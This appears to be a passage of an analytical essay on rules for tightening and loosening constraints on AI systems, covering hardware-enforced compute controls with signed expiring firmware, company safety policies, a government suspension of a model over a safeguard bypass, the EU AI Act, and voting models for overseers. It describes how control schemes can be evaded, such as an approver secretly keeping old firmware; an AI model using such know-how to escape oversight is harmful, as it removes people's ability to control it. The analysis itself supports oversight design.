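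### Chips that need new rules to keep working

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the rules into AI hardware instead of relying on states to obey a treaty. A tamper-proof case would hold each AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and can block it. The rules would be part of the second processor's firmware, its built-in software. Depending on the design, the power to change them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

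In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, controls changes to the rules. Each approver must sign every new version of the firmware with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signatures before it accepts the rules. Requiring every signature lets the most risk-tolerant approver block any new restriction, and adding approvers makes a block more likely. If each approver independently had a 90% chance of supporting a justified restriction, three would all support it about 73% of the time, but ten would do so only about 35%.

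Each version of the firmware would also expire after a set period, such as three months, measured by a clock inside the device. If the owner didn't install a new version in time, the chip would lock down. This is mainly meant to stop owners from avoiding new restrictions by keeping old firmware. Aarne and Petrie considered letting owners report which version they were running, with penalties for falling behind. But an owner might install the new version, report it and then switch back. If the chips prevented switching back, a state could delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and would then be the only one free of the new rules.

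Expiry creates a problem when the approvers can't agree on what comes next. If no new version is ready, every chip stops, whether or not anyone wanted that. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the approvers extend the current version. The number of signatures this takes determines who can shut the system down. With *n* approvers and *m* signatures needed for an extension, it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals to cause a lockdown. For three approvers, that gives:

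| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals that cause a lockdown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | Three | One approver can secretly keep its old rules |
| Two | Two | Two approvers can make demands of the third |
| Three | One | Any approver can stop everyone's chips |

The weakness in the first row appears when the approvers have just agreed to a stricter version. Suppose all three sign a new version in April that bans a risky training method. One of them then quietly extends the old version and keeps using it in a few of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists. Inspectors could require proof of which version every chip was running, but the approver could claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest making each approver sign with a device that numbers every signature and blocks approval of two conflicting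 versions, though they leave the details to later research.

In the last row, an approver that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign anything. Its rivals' chips would then lock down while its own kept running.

Even so, Aarne and Petrie consider the case for accepting this veto. Advanced AI could affect everyone, perhaps catastrophically, so it may be reasonable to let development continue only while every major power consents. This is the only rule in the table that lets any party tighten but requires consensus to loosen. Any approver could stop the chips by withholding its signature, and they would stay stopped until all the approvers signed a new version.

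This rule is blunter than the one for the purchasing agent, because an approver can't add restrictions of its own. It can only let the chips lock down, and it may have to wait three months for the current version to expire.

How tolerable such a veto is depends largely on what it shuts down. A month-long halt to research on new models would delay developers, but halting the chips that run existing models could disrupt hospitals or power grids that had come to rely on them. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest applying the veto only to research chips. Other chips could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules that always allowed small computations and perhaps most uses other than research. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights, because no later vote could remove them, but expect them to be very hard to build into early versions.

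Without forced updates, the rules could only loosen, because owners would install a new version only if it gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from future abusive rules, but it would also let them refuse a fix for a security flaw that had made the original rules ineffective.

Aarne and Petrie describe how such a system might begin after a serious AI accident. The first chips would block any large computation that had not been shown to be safe, and data centres would use them only to run specific approved models. As the approvers added exceptions, research could gradually move onto the new chips. But the starting limit would have to remain safe for years, because nobody could lower it if better methods made small computations dangerous.

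### A company's promises to itself

Companies already restrict their own AI, and they can usually change those restrictions without anyone else's consent. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that approach on 24 February 2026.

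Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company cannot commit to following them unilaterally. The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic could make this change without permission from regulators or competitors.

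Anthropic says it loosened the commitment because the risk to society depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore acted on a forecast, before the old version of the commitment had forced it into such a pause.

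Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one company may change little if four others keep going. But any developer could make the same argument whenever competition was intense, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A promise that a company can drop under those conditions offers little protection when people most need it. If a pause by one company would lead others to slow down, or prompt a government to act, the old promise was more useful than Anthropic's reasoning suggests.

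Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on its competitors. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If there were five such developers, a refusal by any one of them could release Anthropic from the commitment. If all five had adopted the same condition, one refusal could release them all, whereas a ratchet rule lets the most cautious party restrain everyone.

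One passage in Anthropic's policy resembles a ratchet. The company promises to keep its safeguards against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, though the details may change. This appears to allow only tightening, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy, as it did in February, and nothing outside the company prevents it from weakening the promise.

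Anthropic has used that freedom often. When it announced the February version, it said that more than two years of experience had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). It issued four more revisions by 8 July. These frequent revisions show that the policy is easy to change, but we can't tell from their number alone whether they made it stricter or looser.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

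A government can add restrictions to a company's own. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to two of the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. Export controls limit which foreign countries or people may receive a technology. These controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models.

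The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that the order came from the Commerce Department and that the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use in cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the government had not forbidden to use them. A partial ban can have the effect of a total ban when a system can't separate the actions that a rule forbids from those it allows.

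The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision and said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

This was an intersection rule between the company and the government. The department changed its decision without needing agreement from any other company, agency or country.

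The department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. This was a mixed change, like the monitoring swap in the first section, because users regained access and Anthropic took on new duties.

The order's reversal after 18 days shows that a restriction can end quickly when the body that imposed it is willing and able to lift it. The reversal doesn't show whether the order was justified. Officials may have found a real weakness and made Anthropic deal with it, or they may have taken a popular product offline over a minor flaw.

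Governments can also restrict a model without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company can legally refuse a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models.

### Conditions written into European law

The European Union's AI Act sets different conditions for tightening and loosening its rules. It lists high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and companies that supply systems for these uses must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Article 7 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, add uses to the list or remove them. Either change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, objects within a set period.

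The Commission follows the same procedure to add a use to the list or remove one, but the tests are different. To add a use, it must find that the use falls within an area already on the list, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the uses already there. To remove one, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection.

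Some uses can fail both the test for being added to the list and the test for being removed. If officials scored risk from 0 to 10, a use might need at least 6 to be added and less than 3, the point where risk becomes significant, to be removed. A use that scored 4 could then be neither added nor removed. Two equally risky products could therefore face different duties because of when legislators first considered them. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, this difference would need a justification, and the best available one is probably that companies and regulators have already adapted to the existing list.

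Article 7 limits only the Commission. Parliament and the Council can amend the Act through ordinary legislation, which needs a majority in Parliament and, in most cases, 15 of the 27 national governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. They did this in 2026 with an amending law known as the Omnibus, which postponed duties under the Act without anyone having to show that hiring software had become safer.

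## When do unequal harms justify the rule?

The ratchet rule makes the most sense when a missing constraint could do far more harm than a needless one, and when one party may see a danger that the others can't. Unequal harms alone don't justify the rule, because a careful majority can also demand strong evidence before it lifts a constraint. In a simple model with five overseers and a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, the ratchet rule beats majority voting only if a month without a needed constraint does more than about 39 times as much harm as a month under a needless one.

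### The case for a lone brake

The first and usual argument for the rule is that a missing constraint may allow permanent harm. If the purchasing agent pays a forger posing as a supplier, the company may never recover the money.

Tightening can also cause irreversible harm. Eide and Holt give the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Withdrawing its authority halfway through could injure the patient, so their scheme has the robot return the patient to a supported position first. A ratchet rule for such a system would have to specify when a new restriction takes effect, as well as who may impose it.

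The second argument for the rule is that a problem may be visible to only one party. If only the auditor reads the payment records, the other overseers will probably miss double payments. Under majority voting among five overseers, the auditor would have to persuade two others before the constraints could be tightened. The ratchet rule lets the auditor act first and explain afterwards, which matters most when the evidence is confidential or slow to check.

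Requiring consensus to loosen a limit also makes the limit harder to remove under pressure. Suppose the company's managers press all five overseers to lift a limit, and each gives in half the time, independently of the others. At least three, a majority, will give in 50% of the time, but all five will do so only about 3% of the time. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a preprint that draws lessons for AI from nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, argues that voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors" and that a veto must therefore be binding. This supports giving somebody binding power to stop an AI system, but it doesn't show that every overseer needs that power. The preprint also describes its three examples as only partly successful.

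### When should a single decision-maker loosen?

The arithmetic is simplest when one person decides alone. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous without the constraint. Lifting the constraint gains *G* if the system is safe and loses *L* if it is dangerous, while keeping it gains and loses nothing. The expected value of lifting it is:

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

This is positive only when *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

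Suppose that raising the agent's approval threshold from $200 back to $1,000 would save $1,000 of staff time if the double-payment fault is gone, and cost $39,000 if it isn't. Then *G*/(*G* + *L*) is 1,000/40,000, or 2.5%, so the decision-maker should raise the threshold only if more than 97.5% sure that the fix worked. *G*/(*G* + *L*) would be 50% if the loss equaled the gain, 10% if the loss were nine times the gain, and 1% if it were 99 times the gain.

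The same cut-off applies to imposing the limit. If the threshold were $1,000, this decision-maker should cut it to $200 whenever the chance of a fault was above 2.5%. A large *L* is therefore a reason to tolerate little risk, but not by itself a reason to make constraints harder to lift than to add. That asymmetry needs another justification, such as a danger that the parties will misjudge *p* or give in to pressure, or a prospect that they will know more later.

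The test is only as good as the estimates of *G* and *L*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab's choice as how to divide computing power among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. In Gan's scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Doing safety research first and then resuming development cuts this to 8%, but reduces the value of the lab's services over five years by 13%. Dividing the 13% by the 67-point fall in risk suggests that the delay is worthwhile if the harm from losing control would exceed about a fifth of the value of those services, as it surely would.

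But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured it. If the risk at full speed were 1%, the delay could remove at most one percentage point, and losing control would have to be at least 13 times as bad as losing the five-year services to justify the same sacrifice. It might well be that bad. Delay may also fail to reduce the risk if a less careful rival takes the lead, so Gan limits how late the lab may be.

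Writing down how much harm each error does can also show that a design's settings don't match its aims. Marín and Chaudhary would rather overestimate hidden risk than underestimate it. But the part of their software that learns its thresholds scores a false positive at −2 and a false negative at −1. If those terms have their usual meanings, a needless block counts as twice as bad as a missed danger, and by the test above, loosening would be the better choice whenever the chance of danger was below 67%.

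If *L* is human extinction, the cut-off can fall so close to zero that no realistic evidence would justify lifting any constraint. The usual reply is that *G* may be large too. For example, a limit on medical AI could lead to deaths by delaying treatments. Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty about a change supports the status quo only if the change's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. People may misjudge this comparison because a new disaster is easier to picture than a benefit nobody has had yet.

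### What is waiting worth?

Waiting can be the better choice even when loosening now looks worthwhile, if the parties will soon know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a wilderness and preserving it. Development can't be undone, but a preserved wilderness can still be developed later. Preserving it for now therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because the decision-maker can use information that arrives in the meantime.

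Suppose the developer wants to let the purchasing agent share the company's price records with other firms' agents. Nobody can take the records back afterwards. Sharing would bring in $10,000 a quarter if it is harmless, but there is a 10% chance that suppliers would use the records to raise their prices, at a total cost of $150,000 and with no gain. A study due at the end of the first quarter will settle the question, and the opportunity ends after the second quarter. The choices are worth:

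- Share now: 0.9 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $150,000 = $3,000
- Never share: $0
- Forbid sharing until the study is finished, then share only if it is harmless: 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000

Taking the study into account makes a temporary ban the best choice. Someone who forgot about the study would compare the first two and share now.

The last calculation assumes that the ban ends if the study finds no harm, but under the ratchet rule it ends only if every party agrees. If each of five parties independently approves with 90% probability, all five approve 59% of the time, and the ban is worth about $5,300, still more than sharing now. If each approves with 80% probability, all five approve 33% of the time, and the ban is worth about $2,950, slightly less than sharing now. A cautious decision-maker could then reasonably refuse a temporary ban because the parties might not agree to lift it.

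*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal to caution that waiting counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to act later. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the damage it prevents. The economist Sims notes that in environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility favour weaker protection than would otherwise be best, and that this effect often outweighs the opposite effect of irreversible damage. The ratchet rule makes constraints hard to remove, which can weaken the argument for imposing them.

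Waiting also has no option value if nobody learns anything from it, and a constraint can cut off the evidence that would justify lifting it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as people use a technology on a larger scale. If the agent may never share price records, nobody will find out what happens when it does. An approval limit is less of a problem, because the parties can still see which purchases the agent proposes. Eide and Holt suggest a similar "shadow mode" for a robot that has lost some of its authority, in which the robot plans its actions but a human must confirm each important one.

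In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the best policy under worst-case assumptions is a cap on how fast the technology may scale up. The cap can rise quickly after good news and stop rising after bad news. They assume that scaling up is irreversible, so restraint now preserves the option to halt later. This result supports caution, but the policy requires a regulator that can raise the cap when the evidence allows. If loosening requires consensus, any single party could block the increase.

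Gan's policy also depends on loosening constraints. The lab does safety research first, then follows its usual development path, with more computing power to spare for safety as its supply grows. In the scenario, development may take at most 30 months and would take 18 at full speed. If one overseer refused to let capability research resume, the lab could miss that deadline no matter how much it had learned about safety.

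### The unilateralist's curse

The more parties that can act alone, the more likely one of them is to act by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even when every party means well and has no bias toward or against acting.

Suppose *N* parties each estimate the value *V* of an action, and each estimate contains an independent random error. A party acts if its estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one party acts is:

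1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

The action could instead be adding a limit to the purchasing agent that would do more harm than good. If the limit's true value is −1 and the parties' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one party acting alone would add the limit about 16% of the time. With five parties, the chance that at least one adds it is about 58%. If three of the five had to agree, the chance of adding it would fall to about 3%.

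Majority decisions tend to become more accurate as the group grows, because the result depends on the middle estimate. Under the ratchet rule, the result depends on the most pessimistic estimate, which becomes more extreme in larger groups.

The curse also applies to vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues describe cases in which one party can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify, and note that the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Under the ratchet rule, one pessimist can therefore add a needless limit, and the same pessimist or another can later block its removal. If lifting the limit has a true value of +1, with errors as before, the chance that at least one of the five refuses is again about 58%.

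The same arithmetic supports the rule when a limit is needed. If adding the limit has a true value of +1, at least one of the five will add it more than 99.9% of the time. Whether the curse is worth accepting depends on how often limits are needed and how much harm each mistake does.

Parties can reduce the problem without changing the rule by requiring stronger evidence before they act alone. A party considering a restriction on its own could ask what it would believe if it knew that everyone else had considered the matter and disagreed. In one worked case, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two parties, and above 1 when there are four. Setting such a threshold requires each party to know roughly how reliable its own judgement is, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the full calculation in practice.

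They also take seriously the objection that dissidents have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed it. Successful dissent may be easier to remember than dissent that did harm. But lone action could also have been useful overall because most people were too deferential. Similarly, if developers usually win arguments with auditors, some bias towards restricting AI might correct an existing bias against it.

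### A model with five parties

The following model combines the two kinds of mistake. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how real overseers behave. Five parties, say the developer, the evaluator, the auditor, an insurer and the company's bank, review one constraint every month. Each judges independently and votes honestly. They vote on whether to add the constraint if it is absent, or lift it if it is in force.

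- If the system is safe, each party wrongly votes to add the constraint with probability *a* = 0.05 and votes to lift it with probability *b* = 0.9.
- If the system is dangerous, each party votes to add the constraint with probability 0.7 and wrongly votes to lift it with probability 0.2.

Let *u* be the chance that the constraint starts at a review when it is absent, and *d* the chance that it ends when it is in force. In the long run it must start as often as it ends. If it is in force for a share *R* of the time, then (1 − *R*)*u* = *Rd*, which gives:

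*R* = *u*/(*u* + *d*)

Under the ratchet rule, the constraint on a safe system starts if any of the five parties imposes it, so *u* = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226. It ends only if all five approve, so *d* = 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The safe system is therefore restricted 0.226/(0.226 + 0.590) = 27.7% of the time.

Under majority rule both ways, at least three of the five must vote for a change. If each does so with probability *x*, the chance of that is:

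10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵

An input of 0.05 gives *u* = 0.00116 and an input of 0.9 gives *d* = 0.991, so the safe system is restricted 0.12% of the time. The comparison also requires the same calculation for a dangerous system.

| | Ratchet rule | Majority both ways |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe system** | | |
| Constraint starts at a review | 22.6% | 0.12% |
| Constraint ends at a review | 59.0% | 99.1% |
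| Share of time restricted | 27.7% | 0.12% |
| **Dangerous system** | | |
| Constraint starts at a review | 99.8% | 83.7% |
| Constraint ends at a review | 0.032% | 5.8% |
| Share of time unrestricted | 0.03% | 6.5% |

If the system is safe, the ratchet rule produces a needless constraint after an average of 4.4 months without one, and the constraint then lasts 1.7 months. If the system is dangerous, a majority wrongly lifts the constraint after about 17 months on average, compared with 3,125 months (about 260 years) under the ratchet rule.

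To compare the rules, suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous. Let *G* now be the cost of one month of over-restriction and *L* the cost of one month of under-restriction. The expected monthly costs are:

- Ratchet rule: 0.9 × 0.2770 × *G* + 0.1 × 0.0003 × *L*
- Majority both ways: 0.9 × 0.0012 × *G* + 0.1 × 0.0647 × *L*

The ratchet rule adds 0.248*G* of harm from over-restriction and prevents 0.00644*L* of harm from under-restriction. It therefore causes less total harm when *L*/*G* is above 0.248/0.00644, or about 39. At that ratio, each rule causes harm of about a quarter of *G* a month. A permanent constraint would cause 0.9*G*, and having no constraint would cause 3.9*G*.

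The break-even ratio of harms depends heavily on how likely danger is. If the chance were 50%, the ratchet rule would be justified once under-restriction did more than about four times as much harm as over-restriction. At 1%, it would have to do more than about 424 times as much. Parties that agree on every other number can therefore disagree about the rule if they disagree about the risk.

Measuring harm by the month suits double payments better than disasters, where a single month without the constraint could ruin the company. If the system is dangerous and the constraint starts in force, a majority has about a 97% chance of wrongly lifting it at least once in five years, compared with 1.9% under the ratchet rule. This is the strongest result for the ratchet rule. But if *L* is large enough, even that rule is too risky. Once a month of under-restriction does more than about 20,000 times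 as much harm as a month of over-restriction, a permanent constraint does less expected harm than any vote on lifting it.

The model leaves out parties that vote dishonestly to gain an advantage. Majority voting is one alternative to consensus, but a rule could also require, for example, four votes out of five to lift a constraint.

### When does the history of a constraint matter?

A ratchet rule looks as if it must favour whatever constraint is already in force, but in this model that depends on how the parties judge. The chance that the constraint is in force after a review of a safe system is:

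- 1 − (1 − *a*)⁵ if it was absent before
- 1 − *b*⁵ if it was in force before

The two chances are equal when *b* = 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.95, both are 22.6%, so whether a constraint applies this month doesn't depend on whether it applied last month. Each party restricts the system 5% of the time, whether that means adding a constraint or refusing to lift one.

With *b* = 0.9, the parties are stricter about lifting the constraint than about leaving it out. The chance that they restrict a safe system is still 22.6% if the constraint was absent, but rises to 41.0% if it was already in force. A safe system then spends 27.7% of the time restricted, up from 22.6%. Most of this over-restriction comes from letting any of five parties restrict the system, and only about five percentage points come from the extra strictness about lifting.

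If the gap were larger and each party approved lifting restrictions only 60% of the time, the safe system would be restricted 74% of the time, and the break-even ratio would rise from 39 to about 104. Repeated errors would have a similar effect. The model treats each month's judgments as independent, but an evaluator that misreads a test in March may well misread it again in April.

Status-quo bias is one possible reason for the gap, though it would also make parties slow to add a constraint that they need. Another is that an existing constraint is evidence of danger. An outsider who thought a system had a 10% chance of being dangerous should raise that figure to about 29% after learning only that a ratchet constraint was in force. Under majority rule, the figure should rise to about 99%, because a majority rarely restricts a safe system. A party that knows nothing else about an old constraint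 therefore has some reason to hesitate before lifting it. Once the party knows who added the constraint and why, it should judge that evidence instead.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test can help distinguish a good reason for keeping a threshold from status quo bias. Suppose that after the developer fixes the double-payment fault, the evaluator opposes raising the $200 threshold but doesn't want to lower it to $100 either. The $200 figure was chosen because of the fault, so it would be a coincidence if it were still the best one after the fix. The evaluator should therefore explain to the others why the threshold should stay at $200.

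The evaluator could give a reason for keeping the threshold at $200. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of making a change can outweigh its benefits, and that a small possible gain may not be worth a large possible loss. If changing the threshold meant retraining staff in twelve offices, leaving it alone might be sensible. Risk is harder to use as a reason, because a threshold of $100 would presumably be safer still. The evaluator would have to show that lowering the threshold from $1,000 to $200 improved safety a lot and that lowering it again would improve safety very little.

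Bostrom and Ord propose a double reversal test to deal with such replies, in which an outside force moves the quantity first. Suppose the evaluator thinks $1,000 is the right threshold, and prices then double, so the agent can buy only half as much without approval. Suppose also that the evaluator would raise the threshold to $2,000 to compensate, and that prices later return to their original level. If the evaluator would then leave the threshold at $2,000 rather than cut it back to $1,000, it has some reason to think $2,000 was better all along.

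Under the ratchet rule, raising the threshold to keep up with prices would need everyone's consent, so steady inflation could tighten the constraint every year even if no one decided the agent had become more dangerous.

Clarke (2016) argues that the original test needs modifying, that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that defenders of the status quo have a reply that Bostrom and Ord overlooked. The test is meant for quantities that can go up or down, so it is hard to apply to a complete ban on buying gift cards, which has no obvious opposite. Each party could instead ask whether it would add the ban today if there were none. A party that would not add it but refuses to lift it is using two standards, which happens in the model when *b* is less than 1 − *a*.

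### More parties, shared errors and private warnings

The break-even ratio of 39 changes greatly with the number of parties and what each one knows. Each row of the table uses the 10% chance of danger and the original voting probabilities, except where the first column describes a change. With ten parties, a majority means six votes.

| | Safe but restricted: ratchet | Safe but restricted: majority | Dangerous but unrestricted: ratchet | Dangerous but unrestricted: majority | Break-even *L*/*G* |
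|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties | 16.4% | 0.74% | 0.82% | 11.7% | 13 |
| Five parties | 27.7% | 0.12% | 0.03% | 6.5% | 39 |
| Ten parties | 53.5% | 0.0003% | 0.00001% | 0.74% | 647 |
| Five parties, half their reviews shared | 15.6% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 31 |
| Five parties, only one can see the danger | 27.7% | 0.12% | 14.8% | 99.0% | 3 |

Adding parties weakens the case for the ratchet rule. With ten parties, a safe system spends more than half its time restricted, because more parties can add a constraint by mistake and more must agree to lift it. Majority voting also becomes more accurate as independent voters join, so the ratchet rule prevents less under-restriction by comparison. A treaty that applied the rule to fifty states would be justified only if under-restriction did far more harm than over-restriction, or if each state saw dangers that the others missed.

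In the fourth row, all five parties follow a single judgement on a random half of occasions, as they might if they relied on one test of the agent. The ratchet rule then leaves a dangerous system unrestricted 10.6% of the time, more than 300 times as often as before, because four extra vetoes add no protection when all five parties make the same mistake. Majority voting also becomes less reliable, so the break-even changes little. Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect voting to reduce bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

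If all five parties always made the same judgement, the two rules would produce the same results. Either rule would leave a safe system restricted about 5% of the time and a dangerous one unrestricted about 22% of the time. Giving the overseers separate tests and separate access to the agent's records could therefore protect people more than giving them extra vetoes.

The last row returns to the case where only the auditor reads the payment records. When the system is dangerous, the auditor votes as before, but the other four see nothing wrong and vote as they would for a safe system. Majority rule then leaves the dangerous system unrestricted 99% of the time. The ratchet rule cuts that to 14.8%, and under-restriction needs to be only about three times as harmful as over-restriction for the ratchet to be the better choice.

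The auditor could also show the others what it has found. If they understood the evidence, their votes would change, and a majority would restrict the system about as reliably as in the original model. But Bostrom and colleagues note that sharing information can take too long and that the information may be dangerous to spread. An auditor that has found a way to make the agent pay forged invoices may not want to describe it to four other organisations until the developer has fixed it.

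## What happens when parties use the rule strategically?

Five vetoes may protect people much less than the five-party model suggests. In that model, every party votes on its own evidence and cares only whether the system is dangerous. A real party may ignore a warning because it trusts the others to have caught any danger. It may also refuse consent until somebody pays for it, keep quiet about a useful restriction because it expects the restriction to last for years, or leave the agreement.

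### When a party discounts its own warning

In the model in *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), requiring a unanimous jury can fail to protect innocent defendants, even though one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction. If jurors vote strategically, unanimity may produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict innocent people more often. Requiring consensus to lift a constraint has the same structure, with lifting the constraint in place of conviction and a dangerous system in place of the innocent defendant.

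Suppose five parties each test whether the purchasing agent's double-payment fault is gone. Before the tests, the agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each test is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The parties vote at the same time without comparing results, and they consider loosening the constraint on a dangerous agent as bad as keeping it on a safe one.

The auditor's test finds a fault. If any other party refuses to lift the limit, the limit stays whatever the auditor does, so the auditor's vote matters only if the other four approve. If those four are voting as their tests indicate, their approval means four favourable results against one adverse result. The odds that the agent is safe are then:

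(0.7/0.3)⁴ × (0.3/0.7) = (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7

That is a 92.7% probability of safety, so the auditor should approve despite its own warning.

The other parties can reason in the same way. If they all approved whatever their tests found, their approval would tell the auditor nothing, and it should go back to trusting its own test. The stable outcome lies in between. Each party with an adverse result approves with some probability *α*, at which it has no reason to prefer either vote:

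0.3(0.7 + 0.3*α*)⁴ = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7*α*)⁴

The left side is proportional to the chance that the agent is safe, the party's own test is adverse and the other four approve. The right side is the corresponding quantity for a dangerous agent. Solving gives *α* ≈ 0.58, so a party whose test is adverse sets the result aside more often than not. All five then approve lifting the limit on a dangerous agent 17.8% of the time, compared with 0.24% if they voted as their tests indicated.

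The same calculation for other group sizes gives:

| Parties | Dangerous but lifted: consensus | Dangerous but lifted: majority | Safe but kept: consensus | Safe but kept: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 14.1% | 21.6% | 49.9% | 21.6% |
| Five | 17.8% | 16.3% | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| Nine | 20.0% | 9.9% | 48.0% | 9.9% |

With three parties, consensus still protects against dangerous agents better than majority rule does. With five, it is slightly worse, and with nine, it lets through about twice as many dangerous agents as majority rule and keeps far more needless limits. Under majority rule, the parties in this example have no reason to vote against their own tests.

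Discounting a warning cuts the five parties' overall error rate from 41.7% to 33.3%, because parties that followed their tests would keep the limit on most safe agents. But it does this by giving up much of the protection the vetoes were meant to provide.

A party that fears under-restriction more than over-restriction will be less willing to set its warning aside. With these odds, the auditor should refuse consent if a missing limit would do more than 12.7 times as much harm as a needless one. This fear does less to preserve the warning if the parties start out confident of safety. With a 10% prior chance of danger, as in the five-party model, four favourable tests and one adverse test leave about a 0.9% chance of danger. The auditor should then approve even if a missing limit would do 39 times as much harm as a needless one.

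The reasoning also applies to adding a limit. If all five parties have tested the agent and the other four do nothing, their silence is evidence that the auditor's test was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning before acting alone, and it prevents some needless restrictions. But it makes sense only if the others have looked. When only the auditor reads the payment records, the others' silence is very little evidence about double payments, and the auditor should act on what it found.

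Under the ratchet rule, any party that voted to lift a limit can restore it alone when better evidence arrives, whereas a jury can't take back a conviction. This safeguard helps somewhat with errors such as double payments, but not with a loss that happens once and can't be undone.

Having jurors vote one after another may not solve the problem either. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the model's odd predictions also hold in that case.

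### What student voters did

The theory assumes that voters can work out what everyone else's vote would imply. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested it on groups of three and six. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity, and some could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to "convict" even though their own information pointed to innocence.

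*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports a larger experiment at the University of Bonn, with 48 sessions of 18 students. In each of 50 rounds, a computer secretly picked a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability and showed each student one ball from it. Groups of nine then voted on which jar it was. Red was the status quo, so choosing Blue corresponds to lifting a constraint, and seeing a red ball corresponds to receiving a warning.

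The researchers varied how strong a warning was as evidence. In the weak-warning treatment, 70% of the balls in each jar matched the jar's colour, so one red ball among nine was only weak evidence for the red jar. In the decisive-warning treatment, the red jar held 30% red balls and the blue jar only 1%. One red ball then made the red jar more likely (about 65%) even if the other eight students had drawn blue.

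They also varied the voting rule. Under unanimity, Blue won only if all nine students voted for it. Under majority rule with a veto, a student could vote for Blue, vote for Red or veto Blue, and Blue won if it had a majority and nobody vetoed it. A student could therefore register a doubt by voting for Red without blocking the decision. A fourth rule, constructive abstention, worked the same way with different labels. The ordinary vote against Blue was labeled "abstain", and the button marked "red" was the veto.

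Over the last 25 rounds, the groups chose the wrong jar this often:

| Rule | Weak warnings: result | Weak warnings: theory | Decisive warnings: result | Decisive warnings: theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
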